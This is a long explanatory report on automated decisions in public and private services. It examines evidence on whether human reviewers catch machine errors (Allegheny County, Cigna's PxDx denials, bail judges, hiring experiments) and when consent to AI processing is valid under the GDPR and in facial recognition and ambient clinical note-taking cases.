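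In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 so that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could then become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. An early draft of the member states' position dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks with the European Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until the EU adopts a new text, the current Article 22 continues to apply.

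## Whether human reviewers correct machine errors

A caseworker can meet every legal test of meaningful involvement and still miss the mistake in the file. In the benefits example, the system flagged 800 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly. Suppose caseworkers review all 5,750 files before the agency stops anyone's payments, and wrongly clear 10 per cent of the 800 people in breach. The effect of the review then depends on how many of the false flags they catch.

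| Review | Innocent people still flagged | People in breach still flagged | Innocent share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,950 | 800 | 86% |
| Weak: clears 30% of false flags | 3,465 | 720 | 83% |
| Strong: clears 90% of false flags | 495 | 720 | 41% |

The weak review spares 1,485 innocent people, but anyone still flagged afterwards is almost as likely to be innocent as before. The weak reviewers also override 27 per cent of all flags, so their manager might think they are exercising independent judgement. Innocent people become a minority of those still flagged only if reviewers clear more than 85 per cent of the false flags. The strong reviewers reject almost four flags in five, which an agency that bought the software to find fraud might not tolerate.

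The argument that human oversight protects people depends on four claims:

1. Reviewers can recognise when an output is wrong.
2. They are free to act on what they see.
3. They do act on it.
4. Their departures from the output improve the results overall.

All four conditions must be true for human reviewers to correct machine errors. A reviewer who notices an error but says nothing leaves it uncorrected, and one who often overrides the machine at random makes the results worse.

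### Recognising an error

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calls omission and commission errors. A caseworker makes an omission error by overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a flag that is wrong, such as stopping a woman's rent benefit when the payslips in her file disprove the flag. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes ignore it even when it predicts better than they do.

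Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists who read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct assessment about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent.

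Those radiologists could in principle have found the right answer in the image, but many decisions about rights depend on predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will appear in court next month. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked 554 people recruited online to estimate how likely real defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that people who saw the score predicted better than those who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. Participants were also poor at judging how accurate the score was, and the score influenced their predictions differently for Black and white defendants.

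In a later experiment with 2,140 participants, published in 2021, Green and Chen found that people who saw a risk score when deciding on government loans became more cautious about risk in general, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent. A test of accuracy would miss this side effect. The participants in both experiments were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, so the results may not carry over to judges or trained officials.

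Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a hiring tool whose provider built in a statistical measure of fairness. The recruiter overseeing it has to apply EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context. If the recruiter accepts the tool's ranking, an inspector may be unable to tell whether that was automation bias or sound judgement. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, avoids this problem by asking only whether a different score would change the decision for the same applicant. An agency could ask the same about its caseworkers without first establishing which decision is correct.

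### A glitch in Allegheny County

The best evidence that staff can recognise errors comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from records such as past welfare contacts and criminal justice data. If the score for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

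For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

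Workers were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions seem to have been justified, since after investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low and to 15 per cent of the others.

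The result is encouraging but limited. Workers still investigated most of the families that the fault had wrongly labelled, and many of the errors were small. A label counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the right data, and nobody knows how often the model was wrong even with that data.

The workers had two advantages that other reviewers may lack. They could hear or read the original report and look up the family's records, which often contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and an agency that has used a tool for ten years may have few workers left who did.

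### Cigna: 1.2 seconds a claim

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were qualified and formally authorized to reject a computer's output, but apparently had very little time to do so. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the company's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system. The software checks each billed treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary, and sends mismatches to a company doctor as proposed denials.

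According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. A former Cigna doctor said the job involved clicking "submit" on 50 claims at a time without opening the patients' files.

One patient, a physician with bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay for it. When he appealed, a second company doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Few people pursue a denial to independent review, and Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent would appeal a PxDx denial at all.

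Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In a fuller statement, Cigna said that its PxDx software only matches codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. It added that the software checks claims for about 50 low-cost procedures, and only after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Cigna also said that the software automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code.

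This reply is partly fair, since checking two codes against a published policy takes less judgement than assessing a fraud score, and a missing code is easy to correct. But the 94 per cent are claims that no doctor needs to see. The figure cannot show whether a doctor's signature adds anything to the other 6 per cent, where the company presents medical review as a safeguard. A reviewer would have to open the file to find out whether a test was justified for a reason that the codes do not capture.

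Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. They argue that state law requires a licensed physician, not a computer, to decide whether care is medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

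On 31 March 2025 the judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. He let some plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, partly because Cigna's own rules called for a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Three of the six named plaintiffs remained after the ruling, and one of those three left under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August.

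The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. In late August both sides asked to extend the pretrial deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed that the plaintiffs have until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to let them represent other policyholders, and that Cigna have until January 2027 to respond. A second proposed class action over PxDx is pending in Connecticut. Neither side has yet had to prove at trial how long the doctors spent on each claim.

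Even a reviewer who opens the files may be pressured to hurry. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports the account of Debby Day, who worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day said she kept finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name or the wrong body part. In one file, the nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She said her managers put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. This is one person's account, and people, not software, made the errors. But a reviewer looking for software errors would face the same problem if her employer measures her speed and not the mistakes she catches.

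### What reviewers do when they can disagree

American judges often depart from risk scores, and unlike Cigna's doctors, they can't be disciplined for it. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider pretrial risk scores in 2011, to encourage them to release more low-risk defendants. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges went back to their old habits.

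Judges also departed from the algorithms' recommendations unevenly. Albright's 2019 study of Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss, found that the racial gap in detention grew after the scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. *Man and machine* cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether the judge would depart from the algorithm's advice in sentencing.

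A judge may have a good reason to override an algorithm's score, such as learning in court that a defendant has just found a job. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether bail judges used such information well when they overrode the algorithm. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Compared with their colleagues, they seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic recent events.

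An average across all reviewers therefore hides differences between them. A court that abolished overrides because most judges use them badly would also lose the corrections of the few who use them well. In Allegheny County, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that following the tool alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between investigation rates for Black and white children, and that workers reduced the gap to 9 points by overriding it.

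### Professionals who knew that the advice was biased

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained models to predict who would do well.

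Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. They earned more if the applicants they chose performed well. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The remaining 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

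The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, and the generic model's bias against women and Italians carried over into their choices. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before seeing any applicants, both Germans and Italians had tended to say they preferred people of their own nationality, and they could override the fair model to suit that preference.

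The professionals had been warned about the bias and could reject any recommendation, so the experiment directly tests whether people act on an error they know about. But their pay gave them a reason not to act on it. In the researchers' checks, the generic model was right about 92 per cent of the time and the fair model about 85 per cent, although they did not test either on new data. Unlike real recruiters, the participants also did not have to worry about breaking discrimination law.

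Employers create similar incentives, though. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants explained their decisions. They had generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

### Recent experiments, including advice from language models

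In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and their names and memberships, such as a role in an Asian student union, indicated their race. With no AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, participants favoured that race too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

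The researchers wrote the advice themselves, imitating a biased language model, so that they could control how biased the advice was. They based it on their own 2024 study of three common AI systems, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status.

The other experiment used advice from an actual language model, GPT-4o. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave this advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan, along with six cases to diagnose. All of the doctors had been trained to use AI critically and were free to ignore the advice. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73 per cent on diagnosis, compared with 85 per cent for the others.

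Recent experiments largely confirm the older finding that people tend to follow bad advice, and in the Pakistani trial a course in using AI did not prevent this. Current language models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but a reviewer who rarely meets an error may become worse at noticing one. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

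By contrast, *Man and machine* cites several recent court studies, some from 2025, in which officials frequently overrode AI recommendations. One likely reason for the difference is that experienced judges have an established way of deciding these cases, while volunteers in an experiment do not. An agency therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will rely too heavily on the system. New caseworkers might do so while experienced ones ignore it, and the two groups would need different training.

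### What may make review work

The evidence for specific improvements is thinner than the evidence of the problem, and much of it comes from other kinds of work.

The best-supported change to the screen itself is to have reviewers reach a view before they see the output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people AI advice about the nutrients in meals. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice or ask for it, and they followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. They also liked the system less, so an agency that surveys its staff about the new screen may be tempted to remove the feature even though it works.

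Giving reviewers more time should help them catch errors, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on decision support. When the system flags few people, longer reviews need not take much staff time. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 5,750 flagged benefit files would take about 1,900 hours, a little more than one employee's working year.

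An agency can also mix in test files with known answers, as airports do when they project images of imaginary weapons onto X-ray screens. This keeps errors from becoming so rare that reviewers fail to notice them. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

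Planted test files also measure how well reviewers catch errors. If reviewers clear 30 of 100 planted false flags, the agency knows that they catch about 30% of such errors, give or take nine percentage points, which is similar to the weak review in the table. The test files must look like ordinary ones, or reviewers will learn to recognize the tests without getting better at finding errors.

There seems to be no direct evidence that publishing override rates improves decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias, which gives some reason to expect that publishing the rates would help. But an override rate is easy to misread. The weak reviewers' rate of 27 per cent looked respectable. If managers set a target for the rate, caseworkers could meet it by overriding correct results. An agency should therefore publish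 the rate together with the results from the test files.

Day's account suggests that reviewers who disagree with the machine need protection, though nobody has measured how much difference protection makes. The European professionals wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving reviewers this guidance, a way to justify their overrides, and data on their own performance and biases. Requiring reasons only from reviewers who disagree would discourage them from disagreeing, so an agency should also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

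The strongest trial evidence is for choosing which cases reviewers see, but it comes from medicine. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read every image, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, two radiologists read only the images that the system rated as high-risk, and one read the rest. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. Radiologists in the AI group could also see the system's marks on the images, so the choice of cases may not explain the whole gain.

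A benefits agency would find it hard to choose which cases reviewers should check, because it seldom learns which of its decisions were wrong. It might run a model in several configurations and send reviewers only the cases on which they disagree. This would have missed many errors in Yorke's classification experiment, where 21 per cent of the answers that all eight configurations agreed on differed from the human coders' labels. Reviewers should therefore also see a random sample of the cases on which the configurations agree.

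### Who has to prove that review works

Critics and defenders of these systems draw different conclusions from the weak results. In the 2022 review *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues that deployers should bear the burden of proof. Under this proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then examine that evidence, and the agency could adopt the system only after a democratic body approved it.

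The benefits agency would therefore have to test its caseworkers on files with known answers before launch. If they cleared only 30 per cent of the false flags, the agency could not present their review as a safeguard for innocent claimants.

Defenders reply that this is the wrong standard, because the alternative to an imperfectly supervised system is usually an imperfect official working alone. Some of the evidence supports them. Green and Chen's participants predicted better with a risk score than without one. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. If caseworkers wrongly accuse more people without the software than with it, delaying the software until someone proves that oversight works would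 harm the additional people accused.

A deployer cannot assume that its system compares favourably with human decision-makers. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw a pretrial risk assessment. It found that the assessment did not make bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the assessment or with a language model would have made them worse.

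The two sides are partly answering different questions. A comparison with unaided officials helps an agency decide whether to use a system. Green's test concerns whether human review then justifies giving affected people less protection in other ways, such as stopping their payments before they have had a chance to reply. One trial could provide evidence on both. The agency would randomly assign claims to caseworkers working alone or to caseworkers who see the score, and have independent investigators check a sample from each group. If the score reduced wrongful refusals, the agency would have good reason to use it. But if most of the people still flagged after review turned out to be innocent, it should keep paying them until they have been heard.

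## Consent and the conditions under which it is valid

Since caseworkers may miss many of a system's mistakes, an agency might instead justify using it by saying that the claimant agreed. Its form for rent benefit could include a box marked "I agree that software will assess my claim". The woman whose employer cut her hours will almost certainly tick it, because she has rent to pay. Whether the tick amounts to consent depends on what she knew when she ticked it, what would have happened if she hadn't, and whether she can change her mind later.

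### What makes consent valid

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of what a person wants. The EDPB (2026) stresses in a summary of its guidelines that consent must meet all four criteria to be valid.

A claimant's consent is free if she can refuse without losing anything. It is informed if she knows who will use which data and for what purpose. It is specific if she can agree to one purpose, such as checking her income, and refuse another, such as training a fraud-detection model. She must also express it through an action, so silence or a box the agency ticked in advance doesn't count.

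A person must be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it, and without a penalty. Once she does, an agency that held her data on the basis of that consent has to stop using it, but its earlier use of the data remains lawful. A model already trained on her file will not change by itself.

Consent is easy to confuse with three other things.

| | Example | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
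| Notice | A letter tells her that software assesses claims | She knows about the software but has agreed to nothing |
| Acceptance of terms | She clicks "accept" to open an online account | She may have a contract, even if she never read it |
| Legal authority | A statute lets the agency use the software | The agency may go ahead even if she objects |
| Consent | She picks the software although a caseworker would assess her claim on the same terms | The agency may go ahead until she withdraws |

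People's acceptance of terms is very weak evidence of what they want. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) had 543 students join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment. About 98 per cent missed the clause.

In The Markup's *The form asked my permission to share my health data* (2026), the researcher Alex Rosenblat describes an American clinic's check-in form that mixed notice, acceptance and consent. A privacy notice told her that by signing she agreed to share her records through a network of health care providers. It described refusal as one of her choices, but the only button was "I accept", and she could not continue without clicking it. She managed to refuse by emailing the company that handled the opt-outs and typing "I opt out of HIE" (health information exchange) where her name should have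 gone.

Federal health privacy law only requires a clinic to ask patients to acknowledge that they received its privacy notice, but the health department told The Markup that the law does not forbid clinics from insisting on agreement. Clicking "agree" therefore shows little more than that a patient wanted to see a doctor. Some states have stricter privacy laws. Clark Hill's *Dark Patterns in Healthcare* (2026) lists California and Colorado among the states that do not recognise agreement obtained through dark patterns (designs that steer people towards one choice). However, these laws exempt some medical data.

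### Explicit consent under Article 22

Explicit consent is one of the three exceptions under Article 22 of the GDPR that allow a solely automated decision. It requires an express statement, such as a signed or typed sentence that reads "I agree that software alone will decide my loan application". Filling in the rest of the application form is not enough. The lender also needs a separate legal ground for using the applicant's data, so uploading payslips does not count as agreeing to let software decide.

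The exception makes sense where people have a real choice. Suppose a bank offers an instant decision by software or a decision by an employee within two days, at the same interest rate. Someone who picks the software gets an answer up to two days sooner and could have chosen the employee instead. If the employee took six weeks, or choosing the employee meant a rate one percentage point higher, the bank would struggle to show that customers could refuse the software without being worse off.

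Regulators distrust consent where one side has much more power. Recital 43, in the explanatory preamble to the EU GDPR, states that consent should not be a valid ground for processing personal data where there is "a clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. It also presumes that consent is not freely given when a service requires it unnecessarily. The European Data Protection Board gives employers and their employees as another example of unequal power.

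Public bodies can still sometimes rely on consent. A town hall can email residents about road works if they sign up, because those who don't can read the same information on its website. For decisions about benefits, however, the exception is almost useless, and an agency needs a statute instead. British deployers have needed the exception less since the UK loosened its rules in February 2026.

### Skellefteå: attendance by facial recognition

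The Swedish municipality of Skellefteå tested facial recognition on 22 pupils at an upper secondary school for three weeks, using a camera to recognise them as they came into the classroom. Attendance checks took about ten minutes per class, and the school board claimed that automating them would save 17,280 hours of work a year, according to IAPP's *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*. Privacy International's *Swedish school fined for facial recognition use* reports that the school had obtained consent from the pupils' parents.

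In August 2019 the Swedish data protection regulator fined a municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) over facial recognition in a school. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) explains that the consent was invalid because of the clear imbalance between the pupils and the school. Pupils depend on the school for their marks and education.

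The imbalance of power between a school and a family can affect consent even when nobody threatens the family. Most parents find it easier to sign the consent form, because refusing means telling the people who mark their child's work that they object to the school's project, and it makes their child the one whose name the teacher still has to call.

The regulator presumed this pressure and did not show that any particular family had felt it. Requiring proof would protect almost nobody, because families who give in rarely complain. A French court took a similar view in February 2020, when it annulled a trial of facial recognition gates at two secondary schools in Nice and Marseille.

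Consent was not the only problem. The school had used sensitive biometric data although there were less intrusive ways to take attendance, and it had neither properly assessed the impact nor consulted the regulator. These faults would have remained even if every parent had agreed enthusiastically. Under the GDPR, consent can be a legal ground for using data, but it does not make an excessive use proportionate.

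### Live facial recognition: no way to refuse

Police who use live facial recognition on a street cannot ask each passer-by for consent, as a school can ask 22 families. Their software measures every face that passes the camera and compares it with a watchlist. Signs give people notice of the cameras, but people can refuse only by taking another route or covering their faces, and covering their faces carries its own risks. During a London trial in 2019, officers stopped a man who had pulled his jumper over his face, and after an argument they fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour.

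British data protection law allows police to process biometric data to identify people either with their consent or when the processing is strictly necessary for law enforcement and meets further conditions. A force cannot get consent from everyone in a shopping street, so it has to rely on necessity.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, argued that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest in 2018. The Court of Appeal ruled against the force in 2020, objecting to the officers' wide discretion. It did not ask whether Bridges had consented.

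But the court rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate. He wanted the judges to take into account everyone else the cameras had scanned, perhaps 500,000 people over two years. They replied that the effect on him was negligible and deserved no more weight because others experienced the same. This reasoning is questionable because, if judges weigh each passer-by separately, scanning a whole city without consent counts for no more than scanning one person. The ruling also gives little guidance on someone who passes such a camera every day on the way to work.

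The next big case came from London. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's software confused Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he would not give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy that the force adopted that September. It allows live facial recognition in three situations:

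- at crime hotspots and places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect major events and important infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present

The claimants said that this still let officers use the cameras across much of the city. The court dismissed the claim in April 2026, finding that the policy's rules on watchlists, locations and authorisation, taken together, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary use, unlike those in Bridges (High Court, *Press Summary*, 2026). According to Starkey's *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (2026), the decision is set to be appealed.

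The ruling was about whether the rules were clear, and clear rules can still permit too much. Thompson and Carlo accepted that the police have the power to use the technology, and they did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. Their lawyers did say that permanent cameras would make it "impossible" for Londoners to travel without giving up biometric data, according to the news report *Court challenge over Met Police's use of live facial recognition lost*.

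As of early December 2026, no statute deals specifically with police use of facial recognition in England and Wales, but the government announced plans for one on 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the plan. Police could use facial recognition cameras only where they believe wanted people may be present, and the technology would need independent testing for bias. A new watchdog could go to court to stop a force that breaks the rules, and businesses would have their own code.

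The Home Office supports its case with a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, which led to 173 arrests in about six months. The police also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the previous year. The arrests are a real benefit, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence because the announcement includes no comparison with similar areas without cameras.

Civil liberties groups have called facial recognition "intrusive" and "indiscriminate", according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was concerned about practices including scanning faces in public without consent. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the planned law, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks how it will measure necessity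 and proportionality and whether the watchdog will have enough money. Because the law is not meant to let passers-by refuse, how well it protects people will depend on those details.

### AI note-taking: what patients are agreeing to

Refusing the use of AI is much easier in a doctor's consulting room. Many clinics now use "ambient" AI tools, which record the conversation, transcribe it and draft the medical note. If the patient says no, the doctor can type the note as before. The main difficulty here is giving patients the information they need to decide.

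In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients of a New York health centre who had already encountered an AI documentation tool. After a brief description of the tool, 84 of them (81.6 per cent) agreed to its use. When a longer description also covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, only 57 (55.3 per cent) agreed, so about a third of the agreement had depended on leaving out that information.

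The survey asked about hypothetical visits, and most of the patients had degrees, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The longer text also added several facts at once, so it is hard to say which one put people off. The vendor's role is a plausible reason, because 59 per cent did not want the tool's vendor to have their data. Many also said they would censor themselves in a recorded visit, including 35 per cent when discussing mental health.

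Clinicians cannot give patients information they don't have. Therapists at the American health provider Kaiser Permanente must ask patients before they switch on a tool called Abridge. Several told the news organisation American Community Media that the consent process does not cover where the recordings go, how long they are kept or who has access, partly because Kaiser has not told the therapists. Their accounts appear in *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), which American Community Media published jointly with The Markup. Kaiser says it tested the tool carefully and that patients and doctors like it.

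Several lawsuits over the same tool allege that nobody obtained valid consent at all:

- Sharp HealthCare in San Diego recorded patients secretly and noted in their files that they had agreed, according to the complaint described in de Marco (2025), in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the AI-generated notes themselves allegedly contained the false statements.
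- Patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare sued in April 2026. TechTarget reports that they rely on a California rule under which everyone in a confidential conversation must agree to a recording.
- A parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. In Van Alstin (2026), in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, the complaint is that Abridge used recordings to improve its products and that the hospital did not properly ask parents about this. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.
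- A Pennsylvania case, which O’Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office*, covers, relies on the state's wiretapping law.

The Dayton case is about whether consent was specific. A parent might gladly let a doctor use software to write a note and still object to a company training its product on their child's therapy session. A hospital that wants to do both should ask for consent to each separately.

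The Sharp case raises the problem of proving consent. If software drafts the note from a template, the note can say the patient consented even if nobody asked her. The audio would show whether anyone did. But a Washington State judge compared such recordings to a doctor's handwritten notes and ruled that patients have no right to them, according to the American Medical Association's article *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. A patient might still obtain the audio by suing, if the clinic has not deleted it. The potential damages may encourage clinics to be more careful. The Sharp lawsuit cites $5,000 per violation, ArcaMax reports, so 10,000 unlawful recordings could cost $50 million.

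Patients also differ in how much they want to be told. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports a survey of 55 people at an English fracture clinic. Of these, 24 wanted the doctor to ask every time, 12 wanted no AI, 13 preferred not to be told, and only 6 were happy to consent once for all future visits. A long speech at the start of each appointment would annoy the 13 who preferred not to be told and might not help the others, few of whom understood the technology well. A short question that mentions the recording and the company, with a leaflet for those who want more, seems a reasonable compromise.

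### What refusal would cost a claimant or a job applicant

The fracture patient who refuses the software still gets treated, but the rent claimant who refuses it may not get paid. If the agency pays only those who accept the software, her consent is invalid because her alternative is homelessness. If it lets her wait eight weeks for a caseworker instead, she is better off in theory, but she still has to find two months' rent.

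Refusing may also make a claimant look suspicious. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are cheating, and that 80 per cent of the cheats refuse the software but only 10 per cent of the honest claimants do. Of the 10,700 people who refuse, 800, or about 7.5 per cent, are cheats, compared with about 0.2 per cent of those who accept. An investigator could therefore treat refusal as a strong warning sign, even though more than nine in ten refusers are honest. Once people know this, honest claimants will stop refusing, and anyone who still refuses will look worse. Peppet described this mechanism in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). An agency that lets people refuse must therefore forbid its staff to use refusal as evidence and exclude it from its models.

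Job applicants can choose among employers, but they rarely know which ones use software, and they don't want to seem difficult before the first interview. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews and obtain the applicant's consent. Employers may not use AI to evaluate applicants who refuse, but the law doesn't require them to evaluate those applicants in some other way. Similarly, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to tell candidates how to request an alternative process, but not to provide one.

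### The sceptical argument and the replies to it

Some critics think that these are more than faults in particular laws and that consent cannot justify this kind of data use at all. Solove makes much of the case in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). It can be put as follows:

1. Consent justifies a use of data only if the person can understand what she is agreeing to, can refuse or ask for better terms, and is deciding only for herself.
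2. She cannot foresee what software will infer from her data.
3. She cannot bargain with the organisation that wants it.
4. Her agreement exposes other people.
5. Therefore her consent does not justify the use.

The evidence for the second premise is strong. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) describes a model built from the Facebook likes of 58,000 volunteers. Given the likes of one gay man and one heterosexual man, the model correctly identified which was which 88 per cent of the time, although fewer than 5 per cent of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay. Someone who likes a musician's page does not expect to reveal their sexual orientation.

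The third premise holds for benefit claimants and most users of large companies' services, because they click "I accept" without being able to reach anyone who has the authority to negotiate. It is less true in a clinic, where a patient can ask the doctor to switch off the recorder for ten minutes.

The same Facebook study supports the fourth premise. Anyone can apply a model built from volunteers' data to people who never volunteered. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). If 5 per cent of claimants let an agency study their bank statements, the agency may learn which spending patterns go with undeclared income and then look for them in everyone's statements. One person's consent can also expose someone else more directly, as when a patient consents to a recording in which she describes her mother's illness.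 Some companies don't ask anyone for consent. Clearview AI, for example, filled its face database with photographs from the internet.

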